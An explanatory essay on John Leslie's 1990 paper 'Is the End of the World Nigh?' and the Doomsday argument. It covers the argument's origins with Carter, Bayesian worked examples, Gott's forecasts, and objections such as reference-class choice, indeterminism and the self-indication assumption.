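# John Leslie's "Is the End of the World Nigh?" (1990) and the Doomsday Argument

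## Leslie's 1990 paper and the argument it defends

The Doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. Everyone has a birth rank, a place in the order of all human births, and for people alive today that rank is somewhat above 100 billion. This rank would be ordinary if humanity died out within the next few centuries, but extraordinarily early if humanity lasted for millions of years and spread through the galaxy, because nearly everyone who ever lived would come after us. Defenders of the argument conclude that our rank is evidence for the shorter future, and that we should therefore raise whatever estimate we had of the risk of early extinction.

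John Leslie, a Canadian philosopher at the University of Guelph, gave an early defence of this reasoning in "Is the End of the World Nigh?" The paper appeared in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1990 (volume 40, pages 65 to 72). Leslie credited the idea to Brandon Carter, a cosmologist at the Paris Observatory.

### From the anthropic principle to Doomsday

In 1974 Carter gave the name "anthropic principle" to the reminder that observers can find themselves only at times and places where observers can exist. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, illustrated the point with an example about a farmer who is losing wheat from a barn and thinks mice and rats are equally likely culprits. He sets a mousetrap and catches a mouse. Is this evidence against rats?

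Bayes's rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis had before the evidence came in (its prior probability) by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the posterior probabilities. If the farmer's trap can hold either animal, catching a mouse is more likely if mice are eating the wheat than if rats are, so the catch supports the mouse theory. But if the trap is too small to hold a rat, the farmer would probably have caught a mouse either way, so the catch doesn't change the probability of either theory. Carter's principle adds our needs as living organisms to such limits on what we can observe.

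In his 1994 *Philosophia* article *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie calls the anthropic principle a tautology, like the statement that bachelors have no wives. The principle alone doesn't imply that humans will soon go extinct, because early and late humans both live where humans can live. The Doomsday argument needs a further step, from where observers can be to where most of them are. To make this step, Leslie uses a remark by the physicists Stephen Hawking and Werner Israel that a black hole emits particles at random and so might emit a television set or Charles Darwin. In a big enough universe, a few observers might arise this way, but nobody should expect to be one of them. Leslie argues that a human likewise shouldn't expect to be among the earliest 0.1% of all humans.

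Leslie sees this as continuous with Carter's earlier work, which concerned the epoch when most life-giving stars burn rather than the only epoch in which an observer could conceivably exist. That is a fair account of the history, but someone can accept the tautology without accepting the step.

### How the argument reached print

By Leslie's account, Carter noticed the point in the early 1980s and explored it in a 1983 lecture, but left it out of the printed version except for a hint in the appended discussion. The printed paper is about how long evolution took to produce us. It took about four billion years, a large fraction of the time the sun can support life, and Carter inferred that evolution had to pass through one or two very improbable steps. In the discussion, W. H. McCrea of the University of Sussex asked whether some catastrophe played an essential part in the scheme. Carter preferred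 the term "cut-off" and reserved "catastrophe" for something like a man-made ecological disaster, which "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle". He added that such a disaster had nothing directly to do with what he had presented on that occasion.

That last remark is slightly at odds with Leslie's description of the lecture, and our source for what Carter said aloud in 1983 is Leslie's account, not the printed record. There is little doubt, though, that Carter had the argument first. In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994), Kopf, Krtouš and Page, who corresponded with both men, trace it to Carter's "largely unpublished lectures", and Leslie reports a letter in which Carter confirmed that Leslie had his reasoning right.

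Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's discovery from the physicist Frank Tipler, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Randall McCutcheon's *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* (2018) quotes Leslie admitting that he was working "only from rumours about how Carter was running it". Carter objected to the argument's name, which Leslie told Kopf and colleagues had also come from Tipler.

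Leslie first published the argument in 1989, a year before the *Philosophical Quarterly* paper. It appeared in "Risking the World's End", an article for the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*, and on a page of his book *Universes*. Milan Ćirković, in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, also dates its first appearance in print to 1989.

A second version also appeared in 1989, in Holger Nielsen's *Random Dynamics and Relations Between the Number of Fermion Generations*. Nielsen was lecturing on the constants of particle physics, and about six of the 42 pages discuss human extinction. Kopf and colleagues count him as an independent discoverer, but Bostrom suspects that he too may have picked something up from Tipler. Leslie thinks Nielsen may not have recognised that the argument can only shift an existing estimate of the risk. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a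 third version in 1993, which makes a numerical forecast without such an estimate.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom quotes a long passage from the first pages of the 1990 paper. Leslie begins with the hopeful expectation that humanity will survive for millions or even billions of years, perhaps in huge colonies scattered through the galaxy. If so, he would be a very unusual human, possibly among the first 0.00001% ever to live. But if humanity is about to die out, he is fairly typical, because population has grown so fast that up to about 30% of all the humans who have lived so far are alive now. His rule is that, without evidence to the contrary, we should take our own place in history to be "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". He therefore proposes to assume that humanity will rapidly die out, in order to make his own position ordinary.

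The last move is stronger than the reasoning can bear. A preference for hypotheses that make one typical is a reason to give them more weight, not to assume that they are true. Leslie knew this. Bostrom reports his emphasis on a mere shift of probability, and *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) has the same summary of the 1990 paper, as a shift toward theories on which our species ends earlier. With that correction the argument has five steps:

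1. Humanity may end soon, so that the total number of humans will not be much larger than the number who have lived already. Or it may last for a very long time, so that the total will be larger by a factor of hundreds, thousands or more. Leslie calls the first hypothesis Doom Soon.
2. Before you consider your own place in history, you have some estimate of how probable each hypothesis is. It comes from ordinary evidence about weapons, disease, climate and so on.
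3. You should regard your birth rank as if chance had picked it from all the ranks that humans will ever occupy. A rank as low as yours is then fairly probable if the total is small and very improbable if the total is large.
4. Your rank is in fact somewhat above 100 billion.
5. By Bayes's rule, Doom Soon is therefore more probable than you estimated at first.

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic, which derives a prediction from assumptions. Bostrom distinguishes this calculation from the argument itself, which consists in justifying those assumptions. The main one is that you can treat your birth rank as a random draw.

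### The hat and the human race

The first of two worked examples in Leslie's 1994 article is a lottery. Your name is in a hat, and you think there is a 2% chance that the hat holds ten names and a 98% chance that it holds a thousand. Your name is then among the first three drawn.

With ten names in the hat, the chance of that was 3 in 10. With a thousand, it was 3 in 1,000. Multiplying each chance by its prior gives 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for ten names and 0.98 × 0.003 = 0.00294 for a thousand. The probability that the hat held ten names, and that only seven remain, is therefore 0.006 ÷ 0.00894, or about 67%, up from 2% before the draw.

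The argument needs to explain why your own name came out of the hat early. Replying that somebody's name had to come out early doesn't explain this. Leslie points out that this would be true however many names were in the hat, just as some humans had to live early however many there will be.

The second example has the same form. Suppose humanity will either end by 2100 or last for many more centuries, and you put the probability of the first at 1%. Suppose also that a human's chance of living in the 1990s is 10% if humanity is short-lived and 0.1% if it is long-lived. You notice you are living in the 1990s.

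| | Prior | Chance of living in the 1990s | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends by 2100 | 1% | 10% | 0.00100 | 50.3% |
| Humanity lasts many more centuries | 99% | 0.1% | 0.00099 | 49.7% |

The prior odds were 99 to 1 against early extinction, but the evidence is a hundred times more probable if extinction comes early, so the risk rises from one in a hundred to slightly more than an even chance.

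Leslie considers only two possible futures for simplicity, but Kopf and colleagues give the general rule. If N humans will ever live, and your rank is a random draw, your chance of having any particular rank up to N is 1/N. Bayes's rule therefore multiplies the prior probability of each possible total by 1/N. If one future has a thousand times as many people as another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of a thousand. In Bostrom's example, the total is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and a 5% prior probability for the smaller total rises to about 98%.

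### How many humans are alive now?

The 10% in Leslie's second example comes from his estimate that roughly a tenth of all humans born so far are alive today. In the 1990 paper he had allowed for as many as 30%. Kopf and colleagues put the share at 5 to 10%.

The usual estimate now comes from the Population Reference Bureau, a demographic research organisation in Washington. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of births up to 2022 at about 117 billion, making the eight billion people then alive 6.8% of the total. It gives 5.4% for 2000, and the share would have been about 5% in the 1990s, the decade in Leslie's example. Bostrom counted only some 60 billion humans in all, and six billion living people are a tenth of that. Much of the difference between the two totals comes from the distant past. PRB counts 55 billion births before the year 1, nearly half of its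 total, and derives them from assumed birth rates and steady growth, because there are no demographic data for more than 99% of human existence. PRB's total may well be too low, as PRB itself says, and Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls it "far too small". A higher total would reduce the living share further.

If we replace Leslie's 10% with 5% and leave everything else alone, the posterior probability of Doom Soon falls from one half to about a third. With the 30% of the 1990 paper, it would have been 75%. The other figure in the calculation, the 0.1% for a long-lived race, is far less secure, and Leslie remarks that it could be much too high. If we lower it to 0.01%, which means a future with ten times as many people, the posterior rises to 83% even with the corrected 5%. The result therefore depends much more on how large a future we compare with an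 early end than on the demographic error.

### What follows from the shift

This calculation revises an existing estimate of the risk, so people who start with different estimates end with different ones. It does not predict a date. With Leslie's numbers, someone who gave Doom Soon a prior probability of one in ten thousand would raise it to about 1%.

Kopf and colleagues considered priors in which the probability that N humans will ever live falls as a power of N. If it falls faster than 1/N², we should already have expected a total not vastly greater than the number of humans so far, so the Doomsday argument makes little difference. If it falls more slowly than 1/N, the expected total remains enormous even after we apply the argument. The argument turns the expectation of a long future into the expectation of a short one only for priors between these limits.

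The end also need not be sudden, because the calculation depends on the number of people, not years. Leslie allows that the human race might instead shrink to a tiny size and stay there. For this reason, Carter (2011) prefers the term "finitude" argument in *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*. He reckons that if population stayed near its present level until a sudden cut-off, the cut-off would probably come within a century or so, but a gradual decline over a much longer period would fit the reasoning just as well. He calls this a matter of likelihood, not certainty.

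Leslie concedes a difficulty with the hat analogy. A hat already contains a definite number of names, but if the world is radically indeterministic, there may not yet be a fact about how many humans there will be. He replies that some physicists still believe in determinism, and that chance events may be unlikely to decide whether we survive, say, the pollution crisis. His better reply is that anyone who calls a long future highly probable is already saying that chance events are unlikely to prevent it, so the argument still works against that confidence. This reply establishes less than the hat analogy did, since it undermines optimism without producing a definite probability of doom. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still spoke of the argument as having a "weakened form" in an indeterministic world.

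McCutcheon shows how such a version might work, and believes it is closer to Carter's own practice. Suppose that every humanlike species ends after either 200 billion or 200 trillion members, and that an unknown fraction *x* of species end early. Every species has its first 200 billion members whatever its fate, so these early members make up 1/(1000 − 999*x*) of the members of all species. Finding yourself among them is evidence for a high *x*. If you start by treating every value of *x* as equally probable, your probability that our own species will end early rises from 50% to about 86%, compared with 99.9% in the hat calculation. If you knew that *x* was one half, as with the toss of a fair coin, the probability would stay at 50% whatever your birth rank, so the shift in this version comes from our ignorance of how often species like ours survive.

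Leslie dismisses several other objections in a sentence, with references to his earlier papers. One is that Stone Age people could have used the same reasoning to predict an early end and would have been wrong. They would have been, but a rule of probability can mislead the first few people who use it and still give the right answer for the great majority. Leslie adds that the Stone Age did not face our pollution crisis. In other words, people then should have started with a lower prior probability of an early end.

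Leslie gives more room to an objection about two human races. In it, a gigantic universe contains one race that ends in 2100 and another that lasts immensely longer, with equal numbers of people in each before 2100. If you knew only that you lived before 2100, you would be equally likely to belong to either race, and you could not infer from your early position which one you belonged to. Leslie replies that in such a universe you should have expected to live after 2100 in the long-lived race, so the fact that you live earlier suggests that the universe is not like that. This reply relies on the same rule of typicality as the argument it defends, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the rule. Dennis Dieks raised a related objection in 1992, that our existing at all is evidence for a long future.

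Leslie also carefully distinguished determinism from fatalism. People's actions affect the prior risk and therefore the posterior. If new safeguards cut the prior risk in his example from 1% to 0.1%, the posterior would drop from 50% to about 9%.

Leslie's own chief worry in 1994 was that a particle collision might destabilize empty space. Some physical theories allow that space is only metastable, and that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. He thought one might judge that nuclear war, pollution and viruses, by contrast, would all leave survivors who could rebuild a large population. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had judged the danger from collisions minimal in 1983, because cosmic rays collide at energies far beyond those of any foreseeable accelerator. Leslie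 objected that we could not have observed such a disaster in our own past, since it would have left nobody to observe it, so our survival so far may be partly luck. He wrote that one might still be unworried before considering our place in population history, but that whether one could remain so afterwards depended on how much weight one gave to the objections to Carter's argument. Carter wrote to him that the vacuum was interesting, but that with so many more obvious dangers he could not say it added significantly to his alarm.

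## Whether a person can count as a random sample of all humans

Leslie's calculation requires the probability that you would have your birth rank if a given number of humans will ever live. Demographic data can't supply this probability, and Leslie's rule of typicality is too vague to provide it. Bostrom therefore replaced the rule with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Your reference class is the set of observers among whom you treat yourself as randomly placed. If that class is the N humans who will ever live, your chance of having any particular birth rank r is P(r | N) = 1/N, which is the probability Leslie's calculation requires.

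The random-sample assumption is about equal chances and has little to do with typicality. Mark Greenberg made this point in his 1999 review of Leslie's book *The End of the World* for the London Review of Books. Suppose a hat holds either 20 or 40 names and yours is the 20th drawn. That place is ordinary among 40 names and last among 20, yet it doubles the odds that the hat held 20, because your chance of being drawn 20th was 1 in 20 with 20 names and 1 in 40 with 40.

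The objections that the reference class is arbitrary and that the future may not be settled yet seriously weaken the assumption that a person can count as a random sample of all humans. Two popular objections, about early humans and about individual lifespans, fail.

### Gott's forecast and the 17,100 years

Gott's 1993 version treats the present as a random moment in the life of whatever we are observing, so there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of that life. At the start of this middle stretch, one fortieth of the life is over and the future is 39 times as long as the past. At its end, the future is only one thirty-ninth as long as the past. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003) gives the resulting range for our species as 5,100 to 7.8 million more years, if *Homo sapiens* has existed for 200,000 years.

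Gott first tried the method in 1969 on the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. According to Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, he gave the wall a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2.67 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

Leslie assumes that a person is a random sample from all human births, rather than that the present is a random moment in human history. Sober points out that the two assumptions conflict unless births are spread evenly over human history, which they are not. Bostrom resolves the conflict in *The Doomsday Argument* by measuring time in births. With his figure of 60 billion humans so far, Gott's method then gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future humans.

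Gott ignored any existing estimate of the risk, which also matters a great deal. He put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion. Bostrom reports in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* that Leslie accepted the Doomsday argument and still put the chance at 70%.

Gott's forecast needs a prior, because the fact that 95% of all humans will be among the last 95% to be born doesn't imply that someone who knows their rank is r should be 95% sure that the total, N, is at most 20r. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* sets out a prior probability proportional to 1/N. This "vague" prior gives every order of magnitude the same weight, so a total between one and ten trillion is as probable as one between ten and a hundred trillion. Multiplying it by the 1/N from the self-sampling assumption gives a posterior of r/N². The probability that the total exceeds any number x is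 then r/x, so the probability that it exceeds 20r is one in twenty. Statisticians often use this prior, but it is contentious, partly because its probabilities don't add up to a finite number.

*Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (Bischoff, 2026), a June article in Scientific American, applies the same reasoning to current figures. If the 117 billion births so far are at least 5% of the total, the total is at most 2.34 trillion. That leaves at most 2.223 trillion births, which would take 17,100 years at 130 million a year. This is an upper limit at 95% confidence, and the same calculation gives even odds that the last birth comes within 900 years.

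It is also very sensitive to the prior. Here is the calculation again with priors that fall faster or more slowly than 1/N:

| Prior proportional to | 95% upper limit on all births | Further years at 130 million births a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/N² | 523 billion | 3,100 |
| 1/N | 2.34 trillion | 17,100 |
| 1/√N | 46.8 trillion | 359,000 |

We can't tell from our birth rank which row to use. The conversion into years also assumes a constant number of births per year. With a tenth as many births per year, 17,100 years would become 171,000.

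Gott accepts that you shouldn't use his method at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there specifically to see it begin. He recommends it where we have no other relevant data, and he thinks the human race is such a case. Bostrom replies that we know plenty that bears on human survival, and that a forecast which ignores it is a bad one. That seems right. The 17,100-year figure is the right estimate for someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption, holds the vague prior and knows nothing about the actual dangers.

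### Early humans and individual lifespans

Leslie's reply about Stone Age people is that a good rule can mislead its first few users. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the next chapter of Bostrom's book, quantifies this: if everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not in the first tenth of humanity, 90% of them will be right, however long humanity lasts.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, in *Mind* in 1998, thought people who reason this way would be right much less often. They imagined a population that dies out after 1,000 people, each of whom infers that the total will be at most twice their own rank. Of these guesses, 501 are right and 499 wrong, hardly better than tossing a coin. Bostrom replies that they chose a guess that has only an even chance of being right under the argument itself. If each person instead infers that the total will be at most three times their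 rank, 667 are right.

So the objection fails, but the reply doesn't prove the self-sampling assumption, because a proportion across a population need not equal any individual's chance. In Greenberg's example, a larger share of Floridians than Georgians may die each year because Florida's population is older, even if every individual would be safer in Florida.

Korb and Oliver also apply the argument to the reader's own lifespan. If you number the minutes since you first realised that the argument might apply to your lifespan, you are at a very early minute, so the argument seems to imply that you should expect to die before you finish their article. Bostrom answers that the reasoning only shifts a prior probability. If your chance of dying in the next half hour is one in ten million, even a thousandfold increase raises it to only one in ten thousand.

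He also denies that the estimate should shift in this case, because we know a great deal about how long other people live. In his example, a universe contains a million species of 200 billion members each and a million species of 200 trillion each. You are a thousand times more likely to belong to any given species if it is one of the large ones. But if you belong to a large one, you are a thousand times less likely to be among its first 200 billion members. The two factors cancel, which leaves the ordinary estimate of the risk. With mortality tables, the same cancellation applies to individual lifespans. We have no such table for species, so the cancellation does not apply to the Doomsday argument.

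Korb and Oliver's objection that a single observation is too small a sample also fails, because one observation can be strong evidence. If an urn is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million, and you draw number 7, you can be 99.999% sure that it holds ten. Even with Korb and Oliver's own prior, which spreads the probability evenly over totals of up to 2,048 billion humans, the Doomsday Argument reduces the expected total by nearly half, to 562 billion.

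### Having to be alive now

Anyone who considers the argument today has to be alive today. Greenberg concludes that our birth rank can't favour either a short future or a long one, because we choose ourselves as the sample and would be at the start of either.

Bostrom (1996) had already offered a reply in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. In his thought experiment, you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. You think it equally probable that few humans or many will ever live. If you learned that your rank was higher than the smaller total, you would know that the larger one was correct. Learning that your rank was low enough to fit either total must therefore make the smaller one more probable, since otherwise the evidence could only ever favor the larger one. In reality you have always known roughly when you live, but Bostrom argues that what matters is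 whether you have taken this knowledge fully into account.

By 2002 he was less confident. The reply depends on what you would believe if you had all your present evidence about the threats to humanity but no idea of your birth rank. With a numbered ball this is easy to work out, since you can think about the odds before you look at the number. With birth rank it may be impossible to describe such a state, because you can already infer roughly when you live from evidence about nuclear weapons, for instance.

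Bostrom tried to construct a suitable case with alien species. If there were a million of them, you wouldn't know your rank among all intelligent beings. But you would still know your place within the human species, so a sceptic could refuse to treat every place in it as equally likely. Bostrom concluded that unless someone finds a better case, people who don't share the intuition behind the argument are free to reject it. Greenberg's point therefore shows that a reasonable person can decline to accept the argument, though it doesn't refute it.

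### Who belongs to the reference class?

According to *The Noonday Argument* (2021), the reference class could take in every sentient being that might exist, or only people who match you exactly as you are now. Harder cases fall between these extremes, such as whether to count Neanderthals or descendants with computers in their brains.

Leslie thought that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on" whether machines with human thought would count as human. His argument concerns the next few centuries, and he saw little chance that anyone would transfer human thought to machines in that time so that people called them human. Bostrom pointed out that many researchers expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. If such successors fall outside the reference class, the argument predicts only that they will replace us before vastly more humans have lived, not that we will leave no successors.

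Leslie's other answer was that we can choose the class to suit our question. Someone drawing coloured balls from an urn can ask how many are red, or how many are anything from pink to purple, and classify the draw accordingly. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a similar view with an analogy. A person born at 56° north belongs to many populations, and in each of them the number born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. Different classes give different estimates because each estimate is about a different population.

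This fails when two classes must end together. Bostrom asks us to suppose that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same time as humanity, and you think there is a 25% chance that this happens before 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that a later end would mean ten times as many humans in total but a hundred times as many people who know about Crick and Watson. Treating yourself as a random sample of all humans then raises the 25% to 77%, while treating yourself as a random sample of those who know about the discovery raises it to 97%, so the two classes give incompatible probabilities for the same event.

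Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, proposed adjusting the prior to suit the reference class. But the prior is your estimate of the risk of extinction, based on ordinary evidence about weapons and disease, and that evidence stays the same whichever class you pick. If you change the prior to get a sensible answer, you learn nothing from the argument.

Some classes are clearly wrong. You can't be a random sample of humans and oak trees, since you could not have been an oak. Nor can you use the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born, because you would be early in that class whatever happened. Many possible classes remain, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, estimates that ordinary changes to the class could alter the argument's probabilities by a factor of ten. Bostrom came to think that the choice is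 partly subjective, and in a summary on his *Preprint archive* page he calls the Doomsday argument inconclusive. This objection succeeds in showing that no particular shift in probability is binding on everyone, though some shift may still be justified.

### If the future is not yet settled

If the future is undetermined, there may be no fixed total of humans to sample from. Leslie explored this problem with a thought experiment called the shooting room, which Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) analyse in detail in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*.

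Suppose an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. If he rolls double sixes, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise they leave, and he calls in nine new people, then ninety, then nine hundred, rolling again for each group until he gets double sixes. The last group will contain 90% of everyone who ever entered, unless the game ends on the first roll. The question is whether someone in the room should put their chance of dying at 1 in 36 or 9 in 10.

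Bartha and Hitchcock show that on standard probability theory the probability is 1 in 36. The other answer, 9 in 10, assumes that you were equally likely to have any place in an infinite queue. Standard theory rules this out, because infinitely many equal chances add up to zero or infinity instead of one. Any permissible set of chances favours the early places, by exactly enough to make the answer 1 in 36. Bartha and Hitchcock get 9 in 10 only by using a non-standard theory that allows infinitely small probabilities.

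A finite population of ten billion people, for example, would be enough for only eleven rounds. There is a 73% chance that eleven rolls produce no double sixes, in which case nobody dies. The claim that 90% will die ignores this possibility.

William Eckhardt, a critic of the Doomsday argument, turned the case into a wager in 1997, as *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* recounts. Successive groups of people bet $100 that fair dice will not come up double sixes. Most of those who ever play will lose, since the last group is the largest, but each player had an excellent bet. Similarly, most humans may live shortly before the end simply because population grows. If the risk in each century were like a roll of fair dice, this would not raise the risk in our own century.

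Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, applies the point to an asteroid that astronomers calculate has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in a few days and killing everyone. Northcott thinks the argument from our birth rank would lower that figure, because an end within days is so improbable beforehand. Leslie's rule would instead raise it, to 91% if survival would bring the total number of humans to ten times the total so far. Either result contradicts well-founded astronomy. If defenders answer that the argument leaves the 50% unchanged, then it adds nothing once the risk is known.

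Leslie conceded only that indeterminism weakens the argument, and Bostrom does not accept even that. The asteroid example suggests that Leslie should have conceded more for cases where the chances are known. But nobody knows the chance of a fatal pandemic or nuclear war nearly that precisely, so our birth rank might still be evidence about that chance, as in McCutcheon's version of the argument.

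### Sober's test

Sober's objection is more basic. He argues that calling something a random sample is a claim about the process that produced it, so we should test that claim like any other empirical one.

Gott's successes don't impress Sober, because the intervals were so wide. Counting them as support for the method is like calling a coin fair because a hundred tosses gave between 1 and 99 heads. Gott's method implied that the Soviet Union, about 50 years old in 1969, had one chance in forty of lasting more than another 1,950 years. He doubts that anywhere near one in forty repressive regimes of that age last that much longer. The method also implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. But the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that, within various taxonomic groups, the risk of extinction for a genus or family doesn't depend on its age.

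Sober reports one result in Gott's favour. Of the 44 Broadway shows on Gott's 1993 list, 38 had closed by 2002. The date of the list fell in the first half of the run for 20 of these shows and in the second half for 18, which is about what random sampling predicts. This supports Sober's view that the random-sampling assumption may hold for some things but not others.

Sober needs a substitute test for Leslie's version because each of us belongs to only one species. He considers equally old organisations that still exist and that one person joined at different times. If the date of joining were a random draw from each organisation's life, the organisations joined earlier should tend to fold earlier. Sober joined a coin collectors' association as a child and the American Philosophical Association as an adult, and he sees no reason to expect the coin collectors' association to fold first.

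He collected no data on this, but he is surely right to expect no correlation. That result is less damaging to the self-sampling assumption than he thinks. We know of a great many organisations, both short-lived and long-lived, so Bostrom's cancellation applies and a defender of the assumption should also expect no correlation.

Sober also objects that no random process assigned us our places in history. An urn is a good model for a stray arrow, because archers have tendencies to shoot one way or another, but nothing comparable gave us our dates of birth. Leslie's best answer to this kind of objection is a case that Bostrom quotes. An experimenter plans to raise three humans of one sex in one century and 5,000 of the other sex many centuries later. You know that you are one of them and that you are female. You should bet that the larger batch is female, even though your genes determined your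 sex and no lottery was held. If everyone in the experiment bets that the larger batch is their own sex, 5,000 win and three lose.

This shows that we can sometimes reason as if we were random samples even when there was no lottery. But the experiment contains 5,003 people whichever sex is in the majority, while the Doomsday argument compares futures with different numbers of people. Greenberg argues that drawing a particular ball favours the urn with fewer balls only if that ball was certain to be in it. Suppose an urn holds either all the balls from 1 to 100 or ten of them chosen at random. Drawing number 3 is then no evidence for either possibility, since its chance of being drawn was 1 in 100 in both cases.

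Greenberg argued that treating a person as a random sample creates a dilemma. If you could have been born at any point in a long human future, you might never have been born in a short one. If the first 100 billion people would have been the same in both futures, you would have had the same birth rank either way. Leslie replied that we should consider only the chance of finding ourselves at this point in history, given that we were born at all. The self-sampling assumption includes that condition, but the urn analogy gives no reason to accept it. Your existence may be evidence that humanity will last longer, if a longer future would have given you more chances to be born.

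## Whether existing at all is evidence of a long future

The most discussed objection to the Doomsday argument is that you are more likely to exist at all in a long history than in a short one, and that this offsets the improbability of being born so early in a long one. The objection keeps the self-sampling assumption and adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

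Dennis Dieks, a Dutch philosopher of physics, raised the objection in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, and Leslie replied in the same issue with *Doomsday revisited* (1992). Bostrom's notes on his *Preprint archive* page say that Dieks was probably first but didn't explain the idea very clearly or show that the two effects cancel exactly. Kopf and colleagues showed the exact cancellation in 1994, and Bartha and Hitchcock seem to have found it independently in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999). The Tufts cosmologist Olum (2000) gave the fullest defence in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, which *The Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2002.

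The calculation is sound, but it defeats the Doomsday argument only for people who accept SIA, which has very strange consequences.

### How the two effects cancel

Let P₀(N) be the probability that a human history contains N people, estimated from ordinary evidence about what might end it. Under SIA, the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people is proportional to N × P₀(N), because such a history contains N people you might be. The Doomsday argument then multiplies this by 1/N, your chance of having your particular birth rank r:

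N × P₀(N) × 1/N = P₀(N), for every N of at least r.

You end with the probabilities you started with, except that you can rule out totals smaller than your own rank.

Suppose that you put the probability of Doom Soon at 1% and that a long-lived human race would have 100 times as many members as a short-lived one.

| | Prior | Given that you exist | Given your birth rank as well |
|---|---|---|---|
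| Doom Soon | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Long future | 99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Without the middle step, your birth rank would have raised the 1% to about 50%.

Kopf and colleagues illustrate the point with two roads, one with few houses and one with many, say 10 and 1,000. If you choose a road by tossing a coin, you have an even chance of choosing the short one. If you instead choose a house at random from all 1,010, there is only a 1% chance that it is on the short road. Suppose you then learn that your house is the seventh from the north end. Each road has one seventh house, so the two roads are equally likely again. The Doomsday argument corresponds to this correction from 1% to 50%. The correction is valid, but only someone who started with a random house needs it, because someone who started with the coin toss already had the right answer.

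Kopf and colleagues therefore claim that the Doomsday argument is unnecessary if you start from P₀(N), not that they have proved it wrong. They consider P₀(N) the more basic estimate because it doesn't require you to be in the history. Dieks argued in *Reasoning about the future* (2007) that our ordinary estimates already reflect our place in history, since we rely on our knowledge that we live now when we use scientific probabilities to make predictions. Bostrom thinks this position amounts to SIA, though he expects Dieks would vigorously deny it.

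### Could you have failed to exist?

Leslie replies, in a line that Kopf and colleagues quote, that SIA treats us "as if we were once immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". In an ordinary lottery, the entrants exist whether or not they get a ticket, so someone who gets one has reason to think that there were many tickets. The same inference doesn't apply to being born, because nobody existed beforehand, waiting to be born.

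Fergus Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* supports Leslie with an example from the British National Lottery. If someone looks through the records and tells you six numbers that once came up, you learn nothing about how many draws there have been. But if you had chosen the numbers in advance and they then came up, that would be evidence of many draws. Simpson thinks your existence is like the numbers from the records, because nobody specified you in advance.

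Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would start with an even chance of heads and raise it to 99% on seeing the room number. Olum would start with a 99% chance of tails, because most of the people you might be are created on tails, and would return to an even chance on seeing the room number.

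Olum compares this with two experiments that he expects everyone to agree about. In both, you belong to a large pool of volunteers, and the experimenter needs ten people if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks them all at random, your being picked is evidence for tails, and a low room number only cancels that evidence. If she has guaranteed you a place, your being picked isn't evidence either way, and a low room number is evidence for heads. Olum argues that God's coin toss must be like the random selection, because the experimenter could have guaranteed places to at most ten people, while everyone God creates can reason in the same way.

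This is a good argument against the guarantee, but it doesn't fully answer Leslie. Neither experiment is much like being born. Random selection requires a pool of people who exist whether or not she picks them, and Leslie denies there was any such pool.

Olum also points out that the Doomsday argument would make the risk of disaster depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. If a quantum event settles God's coin toss, and every possible outcome really happens, then both groups of people exist, and even defenders agree that the argument doesn't apply. Bostrom accepts this dependence and thinks it might help physicists test the interpretations against each other.

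### The presumptuous philosopher

McCutcheon's *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes another of Leslie's replies to Dieks. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik had proposed that planets are likely to form only in a narrow band of our galaxy, and Leslie thought our being in that band should count in favour of the theory. Under SIA, it doesn't favour the theory over a rival with planets everywhere, because the rival's extra observers exactly offset the smaller chance of finding yourself in the band. Olum accepts this and admits that it is counterintuitive. He says our position does make Marochnik's theory much more probable, but only because its small number of observers had made it improbable before. Two theories that were equally credible at the outset therefore end up equally credible.

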